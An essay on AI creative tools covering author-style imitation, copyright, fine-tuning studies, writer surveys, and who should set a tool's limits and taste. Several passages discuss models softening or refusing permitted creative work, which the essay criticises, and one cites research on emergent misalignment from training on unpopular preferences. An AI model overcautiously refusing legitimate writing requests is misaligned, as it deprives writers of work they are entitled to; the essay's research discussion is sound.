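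OpenAI limited imitation in pictures earlier than in prose. Its image model DALL·E 3 declines requests for the style of a living artist. The blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* describes a similar policy for a later image generator but reports that it was uneven in practice, with blocks on Pokémon, *Star Wars* and the look of a 1950s Donald Duck cartoon. Those blocks may have a different purpose, since copyright can protect a company's character, such as Donald Duck, even where it doesn't protect a way of drawing.

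Music generators have mostly handled these requests by screening prompts for artists' names. In 2024 Suno rejected prompts that named an artist, while Udio replaced the name with descriptive tags. Udio's users still got music with some of the artist's general characteristics, much as ChatGPT users who name an author now get general traits of that author's work, such as small-town dread.

### Style in copyright law

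US copyright protects an author's expression but not the author's style, as Chakrabarty and colleagues explain. A novelist may write a murderer in the style of an author she admires, but she may not copy his paragraphs. ChatGPT told Engadget that it couldn't closely imitate Christie because her works are still in copyright. That explanation was incomplete, because copyright in her novels does not by itself give anyone a right over her style.

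An imitation can infringe if it becomes "substantially similar" to a protected work, and a very close pastiche might do so without repeating a sentence. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Sobel, who argues that a style is made up of many expressive choices, which may be protectable in combination even if none is protectable alone. If courts accepted this, authors would have a much stronger claim against imitators, but those whose own style resembles an older writer's might face claims themselves.

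The legality of copying books to train a model is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. The US Copyright Office has said that a flood of competing AI books could count as such harm, though it called the idea "uncharted territory". Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's books to emulate that author should not count as fair use. They think the case for fair use is stronger for a general-purpose model, because people use it for many other things.

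### How well models imitate an author

The threat to a living author depends on how good the imitation is. A simple prompt can produce a poor one. WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors* describes a project by Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll in which ChatGPT did poorly with authors other than Mark Twain. In a larger test, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the result changes completely when a model has been tuned on an author's books.

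They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage the writers got 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and an outline of a real passage to recreate in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material. For 30 living authors, the researchers then went further:

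1. They bought the author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage.
3. They tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose.
4. They gave the tuned model a description of a passage they had kept out of the training, and it wrote its own version.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. With prompting alone, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, in 82.7 per cent of cases by Chakrabarty and Dhillon's count. General readers saw no clear difference in style and somewhat preferred the AI's writing. After tuning, both groups chose the AI more often on both questions:

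| Readers | AI better captured the author's style | AI passage better written |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

The first figure means that experts chose the AI a little under three times as often as the human (74 to 26). The published odds ratio, 8.16, is easy to misread as the number of times more often they chose the AI. It is roughly the square of that number because it divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's.

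The tuned models don't seem to have succeeded by copying. The researchers found no verbatim passages and little overlap in wording with the original. Tuning also removed many of the clichés that make AI prose recognizable. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the tuned ones.

Each tuned model in the experiment wrote only one passage, so the result for any single author depends on how that passage turned out. The models were compared with talented younger writers imitating Atwood or Rushdie, not with the novelists themselves. Each model had also trained on nearly everything its author had published, while the human writers received 20 extracts. The outlines came from real passages, so they supplied much of what a novelist normally has to invent. The study is strong evidence that a tuned model can reproduce the surface of a style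 for a page, but it doesn't show that one could write a novel that Atwood's readers would believe was hers.

The low cost of imitation makes the finding more worrying for authors. Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length by one of the human writers. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to shape into a book. The models were from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

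Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were AI-generated. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to see the value of writing in its process and intention instead of its quality on the page. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) adds that some voices are harder to imitate than others, and suggests that writing programmes concentrate on what is hardest to copy.

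ChatGPT's July restriction applies to imitation requested in a chat, the kind that expert readers liked least. It does not affect models that people have already fine-tuned on purchased e-books.

### Four ways to limit imitation

A developer's earliest option is to leave an author's books out of the training data. It has to find and remove every copy, including pirated ones, before training begins, because taking a book out of a finished model is very difficult. Leaving the books out respects an author who doesn't want them copied, and it probably makes the imitation worse. But the model will still learn something about the style from reviews, quotations and other people's imitations, and a user can paste in a few chapters, as the fan author's reader did.

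Asking permission first is possible on a small scale. *FicSim* (2025), which presents a dataset of long fan fiction, wrote to each author individually, explained the project, let them withdraw and promised not to train models on the stories. A company that wants millions of books can't easily do the same without help from publishers or writers' societies.

Blocking names is much simpler. Software checks the prompt against a list, then either rejects the prompt or deletes or replaces the name. This stops casual requests and prevents a company from using an author's name as a feature of its product. However, users can still request the style by describing it. Instead of naming Hemingway, they can ask for short declarative sentences, few adjectives and unstated emotions. A crude filter would also block a student who wants an essay about Hemingway's style, and blocking names doesn't protect authors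 who aren't famous enough to be on the list.

Training the model to decline should handle context better. The developer can use the same methods that produce other refusals, rewarding original alternatives and penalising output that resembles a particular author too closely. As a compromise, Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest letting developers train general models on copyrighted books if they prevent the models from producing imitations that aren't parodies. They admit that users can get round refusals by rephrasing their requests, and that training against some forms of imitation may not prevent others.

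A deeper difficulty with penalising resemblance is that somebody has to decide how close is too close. Thousands of writers use short sentences and few adjectives, so a strong penalty for resembling Hemingway could push a model away from plain prose even when it is helping a writer who has never read him. Preference training has the opposite problem, because it pulls everyone towards the same style.

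Under a licence, an author, or a society acting for many authors, permits particular uses of the work, and the developer pays for them. The licence can allow a model to be trained on a book but not to write in its voice. Licensing does not satisfy an author who objects at any price, and it may not help the author's competitors. If an author charged $1,000 for a tuned model, the median cost in the experiment would rise from $81 to $1,081, still only about 4 per cent of the human fee. The author would earn some income from the imitations, but every other novelist in the genre would still have to compete with very cheap imitations.

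Labelling AI-generated books might reduce that competition without restricting anyone's requests. Chakrabarty and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because their readers did not know which passages were AI-generated. They also point out that readers might choose a much cheaper book even when they know it is AI-generated.

### What writers want

The best recent figures come from a survey by Clementine Collett, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Between February and May 2025, 258 published novelists and 74 agents and publishing professionals answered the survey anonymously. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers.

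| Novelists' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Know that models have trained on their work without permission or payment | 59% |
| Have already lost income because of AI | 39% |
| Expect AI to reduce their future income | 85% |
| Would probably or definitely opt out of training | 93% |
| Prefer an industry body to handle licensing | 48% |
| Use AI somewhere in their writing process | 33% |

Of all 332 respondents, 86 per cent wanted an opt-in system, in which developers must get permission before they use a book and must pay for it. The British government had proposed letting developers use any work whose owner had not opted out, which 83 per cent thought would be bad for publishing. An opt-out system puts the burden on authors, who have to know that the system exists and how to use it.

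The income figures are the novelists' own estimates, and some of the losses came from copywriting and translation, not fiction. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer, but that doesn't easily explain such widespread support for consent. The result also matches an earlier survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. *FicSim* cites the survey's finding that 96 per cent of authors opposed training on their work without consent.

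These answers are mostly about training, so they don't show how many novelists would want a chatbot to refuse a reader who asks for a page in their style. An author could reasonably demand payment for training and still enjoy a good parody. The Authors Guild, however, advises writers not to use AI to mimic other writers' distinctive styles or voices, according to The Next Web.

For some writers, the money at stake is small but hard to replace. In *Precarity and Solidarity*, Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024) surveyed 137 people who had earned any money from fiction. They recruited through writers' online groups, and 63 per cent of the sample was LGBTQ+ and 62 per cent disabled or neurodivergent, far above the shares in the profession, so they compared writers who were both queer and disabled with the rest. The first group had a median writing income of about $700 a year, compared with $3,000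 for the others, and 72 per cent of them called AI's effects very negative, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Many objected on principle to training on copyrighted work and also feared that AI would make an insecure trade worse.

Interviews give a better idea of what consent would involve. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to know whether a company would train AI on their work and how long it would keep the work, including after they had left a publisher or platform. They wanted to be told in plain language, with enough time to object. A clause deep in a website's terms of service would not meet that standard. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite another interview study, by Gero and colleagues, in which writers were more troubled by the imbalance of power between themselves and AI companies than by the technology.

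The comedians who tried writing with chatbots in 2023 disagreed about training data. One thought it unethical that a model could imitate Sarah Silverman after a company had scraped material she spent years perfecting. Another thought companies used too much copyrighted work but conceded that without it the models "wouldn't work as well". Others favoured licences like those used in music, and some worried about unknowingly plagiarising a colleague.

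The comedians also disagreed about whether models should learn more voices. One complained that the training data contained too few Black writers for a model to produce a convincing Black voice. Another asked whether a model should be able to reproduce such a voice at all, since that could quickly become cultural appropriation. Blocking the names of individual comedians would not resolve this disagreement, because the voice belongs to a community, and no single member can give or refuse permission for everyone.

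## Who should set a creative tool's limits and tastes

Developers currently make most of the decisions about what a creative tool will refuse to make, and what it will make when the user leaves a choice open. Each user could decide instead, or a community of artists and their audiences could. The philosopher Alice Helliwell argues for leaving a model's taste partly unaligned, so that nobody sets it completely.

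Gabriel thinks we need a fair way to choose principles, and that it would be a mistake to look for the one true morality and build it in. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the right ones could not expect to persuade everybody else. DeepMind (2020) summarises three of Gabriel's suggestions. Developers could look for values that people around the world already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views by a voting rule.

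These methods suit limits better than taste. People behind the veil would probably agree that a tool should not help anyone humiliate a stranger, but they have no obvious reason or need to agree on how dark a painting should be.

### One default for everyone

A single default suits the many people who open a writing tool with no settings in mind. A fixed limit also protects people outside the conversation, who have no control over the settings, and makes it fairly clear who is to blame when the tool causes harm.

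A creative tool's default taste comes from many people's pooled ratings. Guo and colleagues object in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) that when this average overrides an instruction, the tool serves an imaginary person with average tastes instead of the user.

The ratings may also include preferences that shouldn't count. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others behave, and that counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. A rater may mark down a torture scene because he wouldn't enjoy it or because he thinks nobody should read such things, but his choice gives a reward model the same training signal either way.

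Civility is also a poor universal standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* notes that ideas of civil speech vary with culture and history, and that some hierarchical societies demand shows of respect that have little to do with respecting people. The paper adds that conversational agents have no right to free speech. Permissive models therefore can't be defended by appeal to such a right, but the writer using the model still has her own interest in expression.

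Other philosophers doubt that developers have the authority to settle moral disagreements. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, preference training and constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow written principles. They argue that none of these gives controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, make a related objection to aligning AI with users' intentions or with "helpful, honest and harmless". In a University of Oxford talk on the same argument, Gabriel said AI systems must be justifiable to the people they affect and should therefore follow principles produced by a fair process.

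This argument is strongest for limits that users can't change. A default taste that they can change needs much less justification, just as a word processor's default font doesn't need a public consultation.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, instead of simply whether it is aligned. LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: a system's objectives, its information and its principals, meaning the parties it acts for. When a novelist asks for a murderer's monologue, all three could explain why the model softens it. The developer trained the model to earn high ratings, the model has no information about the rest of the book, and it acts for the developer as well as the novelist. Pasting in the previous chapter would fix only the lack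 of information.

### Letting each user choose

The case for user control is that the novelist knows what her book needs and will put her name on it. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had aspirations of their own.

The simplest way to give users control is a moderation filter with adjustable thresholds. The user picks a threshold for each category, and the tool applies the strictest of the thresholds that the user, the company running the product and the rules for the user's age allow:

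$$t = \min(t_{\text{user}},\ t_{\text{company}},\ t_{\text{age}})$$

If the novelist sets violence at 0.9 and her writing app permits 0.8, scenes scoring up to 0.8 get through. If the age check misclassifies her as a minor and caps violence at 0.4, her own setting makes no difference. If it misclassifies a child as an adult, the child gets an adult's settings, which was also a worry about ChatGPT's planned adult mode. Filter settings also don't keep the model from softening the scenes it writes.

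A personal reward model goes deeper, because it changes what the tool aims for. In one simple design, the developer keeps the general score and adds a correction for each user:

$$r_u(x,y) = r(x,y) + w_u \cdot f(x,y)$$

Here *r* is the general score for output *y* given prompt *x*, *f* lists measurable features such as blur or sentence length, and *w<sub>u</sub>* holds the weights learned from user *u*'s past choices. For example, a sharp picture might score 12 and a blurred one 10. If one artist's past choices add 4 points for blur, the blurred picture scores 14 for her and ranks above the sharp one.

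The correction needs a lot of data. An artist who chose the blurred picture in eight of ten pairs might really prefer blur anywhere from half the time to nearly always. Taste also depends on the project as much as on the person. After two years of writing about a murderer, the novelist may want to write something funny, and a model that has learned her taste for menace would then hinder her.

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, worries that if personalisation succeeds, people who see only what already pleases them could end up in aesthetic echo chambers, and art would lose some of its value as shared culture. This seems a bigger danger for audiences than for working artists, who usually look at a lot of other people's art. But even an artist's past choices can be a misleading guide to what she wants. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people who have had little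 often learn to want little. Similarly, an artist whose tools have only ever produced polished pictures may keep choosing them, and a personal model would record this as her taste, building reversed alignment into the tool.

Users also don't always know what they want. Arielli compares image generation to commissioning an architect, and thinks it naive to suppose the client arrives with a clear idea that the architect merely carries out. Some people describe a picture they have in mind, while others give a few suggestive words and leave the rest to the machine. The same person can move from one approach to the other over several drafts. A tool should follow precise instructions closely, but when the request is vague, it may serve users better by offering something they wouldn't have chosen.

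Writers can also choose a different product. A company can tune a model for fiction, train it on darker examples, remove many of its refusals and sell it to adults. Such a product answers one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concerns, since people who use a story generator know they are getting a story. It doesn't solve the problem of material that does harm even as fiction, as happened with *AI Dungeon*. A small company that builds on a large developer's model also usually has to accept that developer's absolute limits.

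### Learning taste from professional writers

A developer who distrusts ordinary ratings could learn from professionals instead. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on professional writers' edits. Their data came from an earlier project in which trained writers improved 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction. It included a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing, and they treated the edited version as the better one. Edits carry more information than ordinary comparisons because a rater sometimes has to choose between two bad drafts and can't show what a good one would look like.

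The researchers trained their models on 1,000 of the pairs, then tested them on 4,729 judgements about which of two texts was better written. The figures below show how often their best model and GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, agreed with the human judges.

| Texts compared | Judges | Trained on edits | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human writing | experts | 99.8% | 7.5% |
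| Longer texts, AI and human | experts | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | experts | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Two human passages | experts | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Two AI responses | crowd | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o's 7.5 per cent means it nearly always preferred the AI's writing. In one example, a language model ranked an AI passage above one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature.

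The 74 per cent average overstates how well the edit-trained model judges quality. A program that only detects AI text scored 100 per cent on the comparisons in the top row, so a model can do well there without judging quality at all. Without that row, the average falls to 68 per cent. The bottom row may matter more to a developer, because it shows that the model, which had learned professionals' taste, predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance. Crowd judgements are noisy, and none of the models tested reached 60 per cent on them, but the result suggests that a tool tuned to please professional writers might not please the public.

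Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their scoring model on new work. Two language models wrote 100 drafts, and tuned versions of them produced 20 edits of each. Nine experienced writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest score. Their average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers' preferences matched the model's scores 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point. When scores were within half a point of each other, an individual writer's preference matched them only 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, so the score is useful mainly for identifying large differences in quality.

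It also reflects the training of its judges and editors. The researchers recruited the nine judges through the mailing lists of leading American graduate writing programmes, and the editors had similar training. For a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by writing students who had published in prestigious magazines, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models with short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of those authors were not in its training data, so it had learned something general, but part of that may be the taste of prize juries. A romance novelist would probably edit differently, as would the novelist with the murderer, who wants flat, repetitive prose that a well-trained editor might feel obliged to fix.

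### Letting a community decide

Mirowski and colleagues want models aligned with particular communities and argue that artists should own the data. They favor community alignment partly because they distinguish offensive speech from harmful speech. Some words that look offensive on a list don't offend the people in the room, and minorities sometimes use them to resist or to mock the powerful. A performer and a regular audience can judge this much better than a developer who doesn't know the venue.

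A community could put the idea into practice by collecting the scripts or pictures it wants a model to learn from, recruiting raters from its own artists and audiences, and training a separate reward model on their choices. It could also write its own behaviour rules, within the law. Someone would have to decide who belongs to the community and what to do when members disagree.

Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) show how quickly disagreement appears in *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*. They brought together three artists and three experts on the art of the Persian Gulf: an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator. After an initial workshop, the artists spent several weeks making work about their own identities with AI tools of their choice, and then the whole group met again to discuss the results.

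One artist wanted to represent Iranian women better than existing datasets did. The artist trained one model on Instagram photographs, another on vintage pictures from an archive of women's lives under the Qajar dynasty, and a third on traditional paintings, then passed images between them to create a single character. The experience led to a proposal for a shared library that anyone could edit, like Wikipedia, and that developers could draw from.

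Another artist and the art historian took nearly the opposite view. The historian was uneasy about AI knowing everything about the country and thought "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". They imagined archives that only certain people could use, so that the material would not serve institutions that had marginalised its makers. The artist denied that openness was good in itself.

The experts also disagreed about what "Persianness" is. The curator described an outsider's idea of it, formed in the West from certain objects and a certain period. The art historian found it in everyday life and resistance. A third artist used this difference, generating carpets and ceramics that incorporated protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom". The slogans blended beautifully into the patterns, but the lettering was gibberish, which would be a minor flaw on a benchmark for attractive images.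 The results reminded one expert of nineteenth-century Orientalist paintings, and the group connected the false lettering with a long history of European artists using imitation Arabic script as decoration.

This is good evidence that people who know a culture notice failures that general raters would miss. The study can't show what people in the region want, because it had only six participants, recruited through professional networks, and the experts worked at American universities and British museums. Several participants became co-authors, which gave them a say in how they were presented but made the study less independent.

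Voting would not necessarily settle such a dispute. Suppose a community has three equal groups with these views about an archive for training AI:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers | open | restricted | none |
| Guardians | restricted | none | open |
| Refusers | none | open | restricted |

The refusers want no archive, but if there must be one, they would rather it be open to everybody than controlled by a few gatekeepers. Two of the three groups prefer an open archive to a restricted one, two prefer a restricted archive to none, and two prefer none to an open one. Whatever the community chooses, a majority would prefer something else, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

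Official bodies are no safer as representatives, since a state arts council might claim to speak for Iranian culture and forbid the slogans on the carpets. Gabriel warns that even widespread support within a society doesn't justify an oppressive practice. The same is true of widespread support within an art scene.

Communities can avoid some of these problems by allowing more than one answer. The sharers could build an open archive from their own work while the guardians keep theirs restricted, and artists could choose between models trained on each. Members also need a way to challenge decisions, as LaCroix argues people affected by AI do in general. Separate models don't help the refusers if someone else uploads pictures of their grandmothers, so material about identifiable people still needs the agreement of those people or their families.

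### Leaving taste partly unaligned

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that full alignment would be bad for art even if developers could achieve it. Together with her explanation in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The alignment problem, as people usually state it, concerns human values in general. Aesthetic values are human values, so it includes them.
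2. AI could come to value different things in art from the things people value.
3. A fully aligned system would take its idea of aesthetic value from people's present preferences and behaviour.
4. Those preferences are sometimes wrong or incomplete.
5. Such a system would therefore miss some art of great value, including kinds that nobody yet appreciates.
6. So people should not want AI to align fully with their aesthetic values.

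Helliwell uses this to support the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis, that AI should align with some human values but not with all of them all the time.

The evidence for the second step comes from computer vision. Some systems rely more on texture than on shape when they classify images, while people do the reverse. Helliwell imagines a system that infers from people's love of landscapes that they like green, and gives them a great deal of it. A system might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep producing almost the same picture. These examples show that misalignment is possible, but neither would be an improvement.

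For the fourth step, Helliwell and her interviewers discuss Van Gogh, whose paintings found few admirers at first, and Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, whose dissonance upset its first audience. An AI fully aligned with listeners in 1913 would have left out the dissonance. These examples persuasively suggest that public taste is a poor guide for new art. However, Stravinsky was a person with a purpose, and a composer like him today would want a tool that followed his instructions even if the public disliked the result. This supports aligning the tool with the artist, which doesn't require the tool to have unusual tastes of its own.

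The third step of Helliwell's argument is the weakest. One interviewer suggested that new art may broaden people's understanding of values they already have, such as beauty, in which case a fully aligned system could still produce it. Helliwell replied that a system would have no access to values that people are unaware of. That is a good reply if the system learns only from what people choose now. But many people know that they like surprises and can say so. A system could align with that wish without being able to predict which surprise they will love. Her argument therefore succeeds against alignment with current ratings, but has little force against alignment with a more thoughtful account of what people want.

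A model that departs from human taste will mostly produce work that is unfamiliar and bad, so someone has to select what is worth keeping. Helliwell's best example of a new aesthetic quality is the weirdness of early AI images, with their extra fingers and misplaced features. Some artists found this interesting because no human would fail in that way. Misalignment produced the images, but the artists used their own taste to choose the good ones.

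Helliwell wants ethical limits to hold even where aesthetic ones relax, because a developer who stops imposing taste could loosen other limits too. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy restaurants where they eat in the dark, and decides to permanently damage their sight to give them a richer version of the experience.

A more practical difficulty is that a developer who tries to give a model daring taste, by training it to prefer what most people dislike, might also make it behave badly in unrelated ways. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained several models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, with nothing obviously harmful in the data, and they became misaligned more widely. This is an example of emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrow, undesirable material to behave badly in unrelated ways.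 In further tests, Woodruff traced the effect to the preferences' unpopularity.

This result doesn't count against every way of leaving a model's taste open. Woodruff trained models to have unpopular preferences, which is different from training them less heavily towards popular ones or having a model paint something bleak because an artist asked. Lighter preference training is probably the safest form of Helliwell's proposal, but it produces more unusable drafts.

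### Limits that protect people and limits that protect taste

None of the four answers works for every decision, because some limits protect people and others protect only a preference. A useful test is to ask who could be hurt by the work even if everyone understood it was art, and whether they agreed to take part. If the work could hurt a real person outside the conversation, neither the user nor an artists' community can waive the limit on that person's behalf. The limit should come from the law, or from a process in which people like the victim have a say. If the work would only displease someone or embarrass a company, the developer may set a default, but the user should be able to change it.

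Two kinds of limit don't fit the test well. Age limits protect the user, who is part of the conversation, and are justified because a child can't consent as an adult can. Limits on imitation protect a living author's income and sense of ownership. Those interests are real, but every successful rival also threatens an author's income, so these interests should count for less than protection from abuse.

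An artist might ask for a realistic sexual image of an actress who hasn't agreed to it. The artist may have a serious point to make about celebrity, but the picture humiliates the actress regardless, even if nobody believes it is real. People behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they would be the artist or the actress, would surely forbid it, and EU law now bans apps that make such images. That reason for a ban doesn't apply to images of invented adults or of adults who have agreed. A crude cartoon of a naked president is a harder case. It also humiliates a real person, but political satire has long done so, and a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph does less damage. A developer could reasonably ban realistic sexual images of people who haven't agreed to them and leave cartoons to the ordinary law.

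The racist character is a harder case. Suppose a novel set in a segregated town needs a speech in which the sheriff wins over a crowd. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it may often still be necessary to avoid racist content in creative work, even though they relax the demand for civility in private. They want designers to consider the intended audience and the balance of power between the speakers. The only audience for a private draft is the writer. Softening the speech would make the sheriff's racism look milder than it was, which would be unfair to his victims.

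A persuasive racist speech also works outside the novel. The model should look for signs that someone intends to use it there, such as the names of living people, a call to gather at a real address, or a request for fifty versions short enough to post online. Without such signs, the writer should get her speech, because disgust at the sheriff is a matter of taste. Editors, critics and readers, including people the sheriff would have despised, can judge the speech once it is part of a book.

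The bleak painting is the easiest of the three. An artist asks for a grey field under a low sky, with a dead horse in it and no hint of hope. The picture harms nobody. If the artist's other messages suggest despair, the model can ask how she is, but brightening the sky would not help her. The company may prefer cheerful pictures in its advertising and produce them by default, but the model should still give her the bleak picture she asked for.
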